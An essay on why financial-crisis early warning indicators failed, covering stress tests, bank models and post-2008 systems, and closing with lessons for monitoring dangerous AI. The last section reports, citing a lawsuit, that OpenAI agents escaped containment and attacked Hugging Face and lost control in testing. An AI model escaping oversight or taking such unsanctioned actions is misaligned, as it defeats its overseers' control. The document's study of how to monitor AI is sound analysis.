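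The study's main weakness is that its data don't show how many loans each lender sold. It compares years rather than lenders, so anything else that changed steadily after 2000 could have contributed. Rajan and colleagues cite a study by Keys and colleagues that partly fills this gap. It found that loans that were easier to sell defaulted more often than loans with similar risk characteristics that were harder to sell. However, models of mortgage default have also failed in a period when private securitisation hardly existed, so selling loans is not the only thing that can make these models fail.

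Lenders may also have favored loans that looked good to investors. In *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig argue that lenders had an incentive to make such loans even when information they did not report suggested a worse borrower. Credit scores could therefore become less informative without anyone falsifying them.

### A stress test that everyone could check

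Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test that simulated ten bad years to set part of their required capital. Both passed comfortably in all 24 quarters, but the government took control of them in September 2008 because they were insolvent. The rescue cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

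In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Even when given the actual path of house prices and interest rates, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

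Refitting the model every quarter would have roughly halved the errors after 2006. In the old data, borrowers with a loan-to-value ratio above 90% were about four times as likely to default as those with a ratio below 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

Frame and colleagues also calculated when the test would have shown that the companies needed more capital for these loans than the legal minimum of 0.45% of the loans' value.

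| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices after 2006 | Capital needed in September 2008, with OFHEO's house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.7% |
| Refitted, with more variables | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 | 3.7% |

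The actual house prices were known only in hindsight, but the rest of the improvement needed only data available at the time. OFHEO's scenario was also oddly mild. In it, house prices rose for the first two and a half years, when new loans are at growing risk of default, and later fell by 11% from their peak, compared with 18% in the actual bust.

People often cite OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as an argument against publishing stress tests. The law required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, so the companies could see which risks required no extra capital. For example, the original model ignored credit scores and loan documentation, and the companies bought more poorly documented loans during the boom.

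The evidence that the companies exploited the gaps in the model is weak. Credit scores on their new loans fell only slightly, and adding scores and documentation to the model barely improved its forecasts. Local house prices and unemployment helped more. If the companies had moved heavily into risks that the model left out, adding those risks should have improved the forecasts considerably.

Publication probably did more harm by making the test hard to change. OFHEO had to publish any revision for comment, and both companies had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget. Frame and colleagues believe this discouraged OFHEO from updating the model, although they could not measure the effect. If they are right, the companies' response weakened the test more through politics than through their choice of loans.

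Even an updated test would have covered only the mortgages that the companies already held. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in early 2006 could not have included most of these newer loans.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Under international rules called Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the risk. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement, so the banks had a reason to prefer low estimates.

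Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose this option. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's own estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. Two banks could lend to the same firm under different rules, although both had to estimate the firm's chance of defaulting within a year.

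Banks' estimates of default rates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical firm, this lowered required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. Across all loans under the new rules, using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The banks probably knew that these loans were riskier than their estimates implied, because they charged at least as much interest on them as on the other loans. The estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates. Differences in model quality are an unlikely explanation, since banks had to begin with models that had already performed well.

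The banks' estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules. But the models underestimated default rates in 2010 by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, and they cite three other studies that confirm their findings in different settings.

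In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), the same economists argue that large banks often used their freedom in modelling to hold less capital, and that this made the 2008 crisis worse. The German study cannot show that it made the crisis worse, because the new rules took effect in the year the crisis began and the loan data on the banks' estimates start in 2008.

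Banks can also respond by choosing when to take risks. International rules require the world's largest banks to hold extra capital according to a score for their size, complexity and links to other institutions. Regulators have traditionally based most of this score on year-end figures. Large banks tend to cut back on some short-term lending and derivatives in late December and expand again in January, which lowers the score without making the bank safer for the rest of the year. Some of this decline would happen anyway, because markets are quiet in December and some taxes also depend on year-end figures. A fair test would therefore check whether banks close to a higher capital requirement cut back more than others. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year.

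### Reserves that made countries safer

A response can also make an indicator less reliable while making countries safer. After the crises of the 1990s, many emerging economies built up their foreign-exchange reserves, which had been one of the most reliable indicators in the early research. South Korea's official reserves rose from about $20 billion at the end of 1997 to about $262 billion ten years later. When its currency came under heavy pressure again in 2008, South Korea spent some of its reserves but did not need an IMF loan this time. The reserves probably helped, although South Korea also had a $30 billion credit line from the Federal Reserve.

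If the most vulnerable countries build up the most reserves, the indicator will look weaker even though reserves protect each country as well as before. Suppose there are 100 fragile countries and 100 solid ones. A fragile country has a 30% risk of a crisis with low reserves and 10% with high reserves. For a solid country, the figures are 12% and 4%. At first, half of each group has high reserves. Then 40 more fragile countries raise their reserves from low to high.

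| | Crises among countries with low reserves | Crises among countries with high reserves | Total crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 21 of 100 (21%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 28 |
| After | 9 of 60 (15%) | 11 of 140 (8%) | 20 |

The number of crises falls by eight, but a country with low reserves now looks only about twice as likely to have a crisis as one with high reserves, down from three times. An economist who saw only these rates might conclude that reserves had become less important.

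This could be one reason for the mixed evidence on reserves in 2008, although reserves may also protect currencies better than they protect growth. Some governments also bought dollars to keep their exports cheap rather than out of fear of a crisis. To separate these explanations, economists would need to compare countries that were equally fragile before they built up reserves, but nobody can observe fragility directly.

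### Should the Federal Reserve publish its models?

The Federal Reserve tests large American banks every year, and the results help determine how much capital they must hold. For years it kept the details of its models private. In December 2024 it announced that it would revise the tests, and groups representing the banks sued it that month. According to Hintze (2026), the groups complained in the lawsuit that secret models had produced volatile and sometimes unjust results.

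In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comments on its models, how it designs scenarios and the scenarios for 2026. The case for disclosure is that outsiders can find mistakes and banks can plan their capital. The main objection is that banks will learn which assets the models treat too leniently and buy more of them. If many banks buy the same assets, the models' mistakes become a weakness of the whole banking system.

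The Federal Reserve adopted the changes to its stress test by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. A Chinese-language news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, gives more detail. From 2028, capital requirements will depend on the average of a bank's last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially affecting their overall level. Michael Barr, the only dissenter, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, wanted supervisors to use the test to look for weaknesses instead of setting capital.

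Appel's proposal would give banks less reason to adapt to the models, but it would also make the results easier to ignore. The experience of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that the greater danger is a published model that nobody updates. The Federal Reserve intends to keep revising its models, although public comment will slow important changes and give banks a chance to oppose them.

It is too early to see whether banks are adapting. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the largest banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any test since a reform in 2020. The smaller fall could reflect safer banks, a different scenario, since the scenario changes from year to year, or changes to the test's models, which the Federal Reserve (2025) had proposed for 2026. The banks also had less to gain from a good result than usual,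 because the Federal Reserve had decided to leave the capital requirements from the test unchanged until 2027 (Bloomberg, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026).

The German study suggests a better check, which is to see whether banks start buying assets that pay high interest even though the published models predict low losses on them. Banks that do this are probably exploiting the models' mistakes.

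### How much of the 2008 failure was reflexive?

The way people responded to indicators helps explain why banks and investors underestimated their losses, but it explains little about why early warning systems gave no warning. Responses can only undermine a warning system that people use. The IMF's models did not cover the United States, and Davis and Karim built theirs after the crisis had begun, so American banks could not have been responding to either.

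Investors did rely on models of mortgage default, and lenders responded to what those investors could see. Even here, that response was only part of the reason the models failed. Falling house prices explain much of the error for the last loans before the crisis, and outdated estimates and a mild scenario explain much of the failure at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But house prices were partly tied to lending, since easy lending had helped to raise them, and rising prices had kept defaults low, which made further lending look safe.

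The failure to foresee the crisis has three other common explanations. The table compares what we would expect under each of the four with what happened.

| Explanation | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People responded to the indicators | Indicators in wide use fail, and unused ones keep working | Mortgage models failed and the credit gap gave a signal, but some unused indicators failed too |
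| The models covered the wrong countries | The same kind of model gives a warning when economists apply it to the United States | Davis and Karim's logit put the risk at about 1% in 2007 |
| Data on lending outside banks were missing | Ordinary statistics show no danger | The American credit gap was above five points from 2001 |
| Officials ignored warnings | Clear warnings reached officials before the crisis | Several did, though most gave no date or probability |

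The credit gap is a useful comparison because banks had no reason to manipulate it, as regulators did not yet use it to set capital requirements. It gave a signal for the United States while the mortgage models that investors relied on were failing. But this evidence comes from one country in one crisis, and other unused indicators, such as the 25% threshold for property prices, also failed.

Davis and Karim's results showed that limited coverage cannot be the whole explanation. Missing data help explain why nobody knew which institutions would lose money, since a national credit figure does not show who owns the loans. But ordinary statistics on credit and house prices already looked unusual, so missing data do not excuse the lack of any warning.

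Officials probably stayed silent more because they ignored warnings, including those from the IMF's own experts, than because of reflexivity. It is less clear that heeding those warnings would have prevented the crisis. IMF staff warned Ireland about its banks' exposure to property, but Ireland still had one of the worst banking crises in Europe.

Better evidence could separate these explanations. Economists could reconstruct the missing figures on lending outside banks and add them to a model whose method and thresholds were set using only earlier crises. If the model gave a warning for 2007, missing data would become a stronger explanation. To measure reflexivity, they would need to compare loans a lender made to keep with loans it made to sell, in the same month and to similar borrowers. If the loans made to sell defaulted more often, house prices could not explain the difference, because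 both groups faced the same housing market.

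## Do the systems built since 2008 forecast better?

After 2008, economists corrected the most obvious faults of the old systems. They added data on rich countries, household debt and house prices, and records of crises going back to 1870. Some of the new models seem to forecast better than those of the 1990s, but most of the evidence comes from tests on past crises, because rich countries have had few banking crises since the early 2010s.

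### The Early Warning Exercise

In late 2008 the G20, a group of large economies, asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which represents central banks and financial supervisors, to run a joint Early Warning Exercise. They now run it twice a year. It covers tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do great damage.

John Lipsky, then the IMF's second-in-command, explained the purpose in a blog post (Lipsky 2010, *Forewarned Is Forearmed*). Before the crisis, analysts had seen separate weaknesses but not connected them. Each warning should therefore include a plausible scenario, the consequences of doing nothing and a specific remedy. In 2006, for example, analysts might have warned of a possible 15% fall in American house prices, pointed out that nobody knew which banks would bear the losses, and advised supervisors to find out.

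The exercise covers rich and emerging economies. According to the IMF's design paper (2010), it aims to prevent crises and limit their damage, not to predict when they will start. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) adds that the IMF usually leads on economic and government-debt risks over the medium to long term, and the FSB on more immediate regulatory problems.

The arrangements also protect IMF staff from some of the pressures that had softened their earlier warnings. According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), a small team outside the usual departments prepares the IMF's part and reports only to the second-in-command. Other departments do not review its work. About 50 ministers and central bank governors hear the results in a confidential session. The FSB's part first goes to all members of one of its committees, who can object, and it prompts less discussion.

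The evaluators' best example of a success is the IMF's April 2013 presentation, which discussed what might happen as central banks ended their emergency policies. A month later the Federal Reserve hinted that it would buy fewer bonds, and investors pulled money out of emerging economies. The public *Global Financial Stability Report* discussed this danger only afterwards. It was also late to discuss the effects of the 2014 fall in oil prices and the 2015 turmoil in Chinese markets.

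One success is weak evidence, because outsiders cannot see how many other scenarios the team presented. Confidentiality also limits who can act on a warning. Fewer than a third of the IMF's member countries have direct access to the presentations, and even in those countries most senior officials do not know what was discussed. *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* argues that the IMF and the FSB have not taken full advantage of their collaboration.

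### The IMF's models for rich countries

The IMF also built new statistical models, for rich countries in 2009 and for emerging economies in 2013. *A Model to Assess the Probabilities of Growth, Fiscal, and Financial Crises* (Basu, Chamon and Crowe, 2017) describes a revised version of the signals approach, with separate models for sharp slowdowns in growth, sudden cuts in government deficits, and financial crises, which include banking and currency crises.

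The three economists chose each indicator's threshold to minimise the sum of two errors:

*z* = share of crises missed + share of calm years wrongly flagged

*z* ranges from 0 for a perfect indicator to 1 for a useless one. This rule gives more weight to missed crises than the noise-to-signal ratio does. If 5% of country-years precede a crisis, missing one crisis counts as much as 19 false alarms. The model then adds up the signals, weighting each indicator by (1 − *z*)/*z*. An indicator with a *z* of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.67, while one with a *z* of 0.8 gets 0.25.

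For rich countries, the economists used data from 1985 to 2007 to set the thresholds and weights. The three models' average *z* was 0.30 in that period, but the financial crisis model's *z* was 0.96 in 2008–10. A model with that score that caught half of the crises would also flag 46% of the calm years, so it was almost useless in the crisis that had inspired it, even though the economists had included household debt because of its role in 2008. They suggest that the model lacked data on banks' links with troubled American banks, and the IMF has since added a separate model of such links.

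The models for emerging economies did better. Calibrated on data up to 2007, they had an average *z* of 0.65 for 2008–10, about the same as the signals approach in earlier tests. At that level, a model that caught half of the crises would also flag 15% of calm years.

The models also have practical problems. The best threshold for an indicator sometimes changes sharply from one round to the next, and a small revision to a country's data can move the country across a threshold. Basu and his co-authors also worry about "signal fatigue", in which policymakers stop listening after repeated warnings that a crisis is imminent. They therefore recommend telling governments about weaknesses rather than predicting when a crisis will happen.

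### Credit booms and rising prices

Economists can also study more crises by going further back in time. In 2012 Schularick and Taylor used bank lending data from 14 rich countries over about 140 years. They found that when loan growth over the previous five years was one standard deviation higher (about seven percentage points a year), the chance of a crisis in a given year was 2.8 percentage points higher. The average chance was just under 4%.

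A common measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crisis year a higher score than a randomly chosen calm year. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Schularick and Taylor's main model scored 0.72 on all the data, and 0.65 when they forecast the years after 1983 using only earlier data. Credit growth therefore helps predict crises, but not well enough to identify them reliably.

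Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, using a different list of crises from Schularick and Taylor's, and got almost the same result. They then looked for credit booms that came with rising share or house prices. A country is in their "red zone" for businesses if its three-year growth in business debt relative to GDP is in the top fifth of the sample and its growth in share prices is in the top third. The red zone for households uses household debt and house prices.

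In normal times, a crisis followed within three years in about 7% of cases. The table shows how often a crisis followed a red zone. The last row uses looser thresholds, the top two-fifths for debt and the top two-thirds for prices.

| Signal | Country-years flagged | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises with a warning | Other years with a warning in the previous three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
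| Business | 75 | 34 (45%) | 20 of 50 | 11% |
| Household | 114 | 42 (37%) | 21 of 44 | 16% |
| Either | 170 | 61 (36%) | 32 of 50 | 21% |
| Both | 19 | 15 (79%) | 7 of 44 | 3% |
| Either, looser thresholds | 515 | 103 (20%) | 41 of 50 | 59% |

For the "either" signal, the noise-to-signal ratio is about 0.33, compared with about 0.61 for the signals approach in the Asian crisis. The comparison favors the newer study because it tests the red zone mostly on the data used to set the thresholds. But the last column overstates the false alarms, since it includes calm years between a correct warning and the crisis.

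The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, so this signal would have warned of the 2008 crisis years ahead. To check whether their results depended on hindsight, Greenwood and colleagues set each year's thresholds using only data up to that year. A household red zone then raised the chance of a crisis by 24 percentage points instead of 30, and a business red zone raised it by 34 points instead of 38. Leaving out all data after 2000 barely changed the business result and strengthened the household one. These checks make luck a less likely explanation, although the economists still chose the indicators after 2008.

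The 79% for countries in both red zones is much less certain because it comes from 19 country-years, several of which belong to the same episode, as with Spain and Iceland in 2005–07. The household signal was uninformative in developing countries, though the data there were limited.

Red zones in other countries also matter. Germany was nowhere near a red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in one. A version of the model that includes this put Germany's risk of a crisis within three years at 37%. Borio and Drehmann's rule, which used only domestic booms, had missed Germany. But the world has had only two or three such waves of red zones since 1980, and the model was fitted partly to what followed the last one.

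Loosening the thresholds catches nine more crises but flags about 460 more calm years, or roughly 50 for each extra crisis. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that governments should act on at least the strongest signals unless false alarms are implausibly expensive. Their conclusion again assumes that the action works.

Bordo (2017) objects that financial crises have had many causes, and that many serious ones did not follow a credit-driven boom in asset prices. Greenwood's figures partly support this. Of the 50 crises, 18 came without a red zone, so a government that watched only for booms would have missed them.

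### Does machine learning help?

The binary trees described earlier are a simple form of machine learning. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) compared several machine-learning models with a logit, using data on 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2016. The best one averaged hundreds of decision trees. With both models set to catch 80% of crises, the false-alarm rate was 31% for the logit and 18% for the trees.

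If 7% of observations came before a crisis and these figures are shares of calm years, about 16% of the logit's alarms would be right, compared with 25% of the trees'. That is a large improvement, but three in four of the trees' alarms would still be false.

The two most important predictors were credit growth and the yield curve, which compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. The risk of a crisis was higher when long-term rates were close to or below short-term rates, especially if interest rates were low and credit was growing fast. Share and house prices mattered less than in Greenwood's study, so economists still disagree about which predictors to combine with credit.

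They also disagree about whether machine learning helps. Bluwstein and colleagues cite several studies in its favour, including one by Fouliard and colleagues (2019), who combined regressions, decision trees and other models to forecast crises in seven countries between 1985 and 2018. But Beutel and colleagues (2018) found that a logit model consistently forecast better than machine-learning models on quarterly data since 1970. That period may have been too short to give flexible models enough crises to learn from.

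Which model performs best can also depend on the test. In backtesting, economists fit a model using only earlier data, as a real forecaster must. In cross-validation, they hold out one part of the data at a time and fit the model to the rest, which may include later crises. When IMF staff compared models of banking crises, one method did very well in backtesting but was almost useless in cross-validation (Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues 2021, *How to Assess Country Risk*). The logit did well in cross-validation but poorly in backtesting. The staff chose a random forest, an average of many decision trees, because it did well in both.

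The random forest uses 31 variables and was trained on data from 117 countries. It put Iceland and Ireland near the top of the risk rankings for 2007. However, when rating a country, the staff left out only that country's data for the year in question and the adjacent years. The model was therefore trained on the 2008 crises in other countries and could not have produced those ratings in 2007.

A similar model of government debt crises passed a stricter test. Using data up to 2007, it gave Greece a 13% risk in 2009, which was extremely high for a rich country, and Greece's crisis came in 2010. But the test used some revised budget figures that were not available at the time. Wiseman and colleagues also acknowledge that machine learning cannot predict a crisis that involves new kinds of shocks or spreads in new ways.

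### The credit gap becomes a guide to policy

The BIS's credit gap, which measures how far credit is above its trend, now has an official role. In 2010 the Basel Committee introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must build up during a boom and can use in a crisis. The committee's guide for setting it starts when the credit gap reaches two percentage points and rises to a maximum at ten:

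buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of six points therefore suggests a buffer of 1.25% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. National authorities may depart from the guide if other evidence supports a different buffer.

Edge and Meisenzahl showed in 2011 that later estimates of the American credit-to-GDP gap often differed from the original ones by as much as the gap itself. Most of the change came from recalculating the trend as new years were added, not from corrections to the data. This is a serious problem for measuring the size of a boom, but it matters less for forecasting, because the BIS had tested the gap as it would have looked at the time.

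After a crash, the trend can also stay too high for the gap to detect a new boom. Suppose credit rises to 160% of GDP in a boom and then falls to 130%, while the trend is still at 150%. Credit could then grow quickly to 145% of GDP and the gap would still be negative, so the guide would indicate no buffer.

Authorities have used the guide in different ways. Hong Kong had a large credit gap and raised its buffer in steps to 2.5% by 2019. The United States has kept its buffer at zero. Britain set its buffer at 2% from July 2023 although its credit gap was negative, because the Bank of England wants banks to hold some of this capital even in normal times. Several other countries have adopted the same approach, which depends less on forecasting because it protects banks even when no warning comes.

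### Do markets recover more slowly before a crash?

Some researchers have looked for warnings that don't depend on economic theory at all. Near some kinds of tipping point, a system takes longer to recover from small shocks. Ecologists and climate scientists call this critical slowing down. In a simple model, each period's distance from normal is a fraction *a* of the previous distance, plus a new random shock:

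*x*ₜ₊₁ = *ax*ₜ + shock

After five periods, 3% of a disturbance remains if *a* is 0.5, and 59% remains if *a* is 0.9. As *a* approaches 1, each value becomes more like the one before it, so autocorrelation rises. The variance also rises, because it equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*². Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance about four times as large.

Guttal and colleagues (2016) looked for these signs in three American and two European share indices before major crashes of the past century. Variance rose, but autocorrelation did not rise with it. This suggests that the shocks were getting larger, not that markets were recovering more slowly. The researchers concluded that crashes probably don't happen at this kind of tipping point, and warned that rising variance could give false alarms.

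Diks, Hommes and Wang (2019) found some evidence of critical slowing down before the crash of October 1987, but mixed results for the Asian crisis, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the 2008 crisis. A warning system needs more than one fairly clear case in four. Both studies also concern falls in market prices, many of which never lead to a banking crisis. In 1987, for example, American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day, but no general banking collapse followed.

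### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, and customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Credit Suisse, which had suffered years of scandals and losses, needed a rescue nine days later.

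The main indicators in this section could hardly have identified either bank, because they are designed to detect fast growth in credit and asset prices across a country. At the end of 2022, the American credit gap was negative and the buffer was zero. Switzerland had reintroduced extra capital requirements for domestic home loans in September 2022, but those loans were not Credit Suisse's main problem.

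The American yield curve was a warning of sorts in 2022, when long-term interest rates fell below short-term ones. According to Bluwstein and colleagues, though, such an inversion is most dangerous when interest rates are low and credit is growing fast, whereas in 2022 interest rates were rising quickly.

Information about the individual banks was more useful. The Federal Reserve's review in April 2023 found that its supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms of Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. They had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had been slow to make it fix the problems they found. The price of insurance against Credit Suisse's default had jumped in October 2022.

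Laeven and Valencia count neither episode as a systemic crisis, so a national model that gave no warning was correct by their standard, even though Switzerland had to rescue one of its largest banks.

### Official warnings about AI shares

In October 2025, the IMF and the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall sharply if investors lost confidence in AI. In January 2026, BIS economists pointed out that companies were increasingly paying for AI investment with debt instead of their own cash.

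By November 2026 the warnings had become more detailed. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, said in a speech that investment funds in the euro area had greatly increased their holdings of AI shares and debt, which exposed household savings to losses (The Brussels Times, *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors*, 2026). Two days later, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that share prices depended on very ambitious profit forecasts. AI companies also invest in one another and buy one another's products, which makes it hard to tell how much demand is real.

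Borrowing could spread losses beyond shareholders, a risk that The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) highlights in its account of the review. Some of the debt is in euros, which directly exposes European investors, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The ECB thought banks had little direct exposure but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other financial firms. The Federal Reserve's policy committee also drew attention to risks from AI (Central Banking, *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble*, 2026).

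These warnings give a better description of how losses might spread than most official reports gave in spring 2007. But they give no probability or time period, so nobody can score them as forecasts. AI shares had already fallen that autumn before the ECB published its review, and the ECB called this "recent volatility". A fall in share prices is not a banking crisis, and the ECB still considered banks well placed to absorb losses.

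Greenwood's red zone is a more testable standard. Over three years, share prices would have to rise by about 30% after inflation and business debt by about nine percentage points of GDP, so a boom in AI shares alone would not be enough. For an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States, the debt threshold means about $2.7 trillion more business debt than if debt had only kept pace with GDP.

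## What does this record imply for monitoring dangerous AI?

Central banks mostly watch AI as an investment that could lose its value. AI developers, governments and independent testers watch for other dangers, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computers on a large scale, or acting against the wishes of the people who run it. They face many of the problems economists faced in trying to predict financial crises, and some have borrowed ideas from bank supervision.

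### Today's warning signs

The largest AI developers have written safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks list dangerous abilities and set a capability threshold for each. The lists usually include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automating AI research. A developer whose model reaches a threshold is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place before going further. Automated research is included because AI that speeds up its own development leaves people less time to notice and fix problems.

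METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, tracks a more general indicator called the time horizon. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. The time horizon measures ability rather than danger. A model that can do a week's work on its own may be safe, but if it is unsafe, it could do more damage than a less capable one.

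Incident reports cover failures that have already happened. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) by mid-October 2026. A month later, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The two figures may count different things, and no court has tested the allegation yet. But a developer that chooses which incidents to publish can make itself look safer, much as a government can when it reports its own reserves.

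Some developers also let outside assessors work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer do so, comparing the assessors to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this proposal and rejects the comparison, mainly because METR is less independent of Anthropic than a government supervisor is of a bank.

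### Thresholds without past catastrophes

Laeven and Valencia list 164 banking crises, so an economist can count how often an indicator signaled before a crisis and how often it signaled at other times. No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale that the safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so in the signals approach's four-group table, both groups for the months before a crisis would be empty. A tester could count false alarms but could not calculate the share of catastrophes caught or the noise-to-signal ratio.

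The lack of catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose each new model has a probability *p* of causing one. The chance that 100 models in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. A hundred safe releases would be fairly strong evidence against a risk above 3% per model, but a risk of 1%, which few people would accept, would still be quite possible. The next model will also be more capable than the hundred before it, so its risk may be higher.

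Developers therefore have to set thresholds by argument, and it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic treats one of its thresholds, which concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, as an early warning. In its public report of August 2026, the company put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

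METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR staff had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated how quickly its models were improving compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. They used an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

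| Estimate | Rate of improvement, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Every range in the table includes a factor of two. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the total rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8, so whether the threshold has been reached could depend on whether it counts other causes, such as extra staff and computing power. Belgium's property prices were just as close to Borio and Drehmann's threshold in 2006, but the two economists could look up what later happened to Belgium's banks. There is no such record yet of what happens after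 AI doubles the speed of AI research.

A correct conclusion can also rest on weak evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

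More data might help less than hoped. The property-price threshold with the best record up to 2003 caught only one of the next 14 crises. The main disadvantage of a threshold based on argument rather than data is that nobody knows how often it will be wrong. If an AI model crosses such a threshold, that is a good reason to examine the model more closely, but a poor indication of how dangerous it is.

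### Dangers that the tests may miss

The early models of currency crises used budget deficits and falling reserves as warning signs, and Davis and Karim's models of banking crises used recessions and falling currencies. Neither set of signs fits what happened in the United States in 2007. Tests of AI also reflect the dangers their designers had in mind.

Sometimes the tests are designed to detect an extreme version of a danger and miss a milder one. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR criticised the company for concentrating on whether AI could fully automate research. AI could greatly speed up research before it can fully automate it, and the extra speed could contribute to a catastrophe.

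Some abilities are also harder to test than others. Tests are easiest to write for tasks with a clear right answer, such as fixing a bug or finding a security flaw. They are harder to write for tasks without one, such as persuading an official over several months or quietly influencing a company's decisions. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) points out that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. He expects it to become harder to judge how capable AI is as it overtakes people in more areas.

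A good test result may cover only a narrow range of behavior, as a serious incident in July 2026 shows. According to the California lawsuit, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for more than two days. Pachocki writes that the agents kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people into helping them, but took other actions that were clearly out of bounds. They might have passed a test that checked only whether they would deceive people.

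Most tests also examine one AI model at a time. Early warning systems that model countries individually are poorly suited to a crisis that spreads, and tests of individual AI models have the same problem when many agents work together or deal with agents from other companies. Pachocki says today's models need to cope with a variety of other AIs in quickly changing surroundings. Other dangers depend less on what a model can do than on who controls it. He warns that a few people with a large computer could soon do work that would have taken thousands of experts. Testing the model would not show whether those people intended to seize power.

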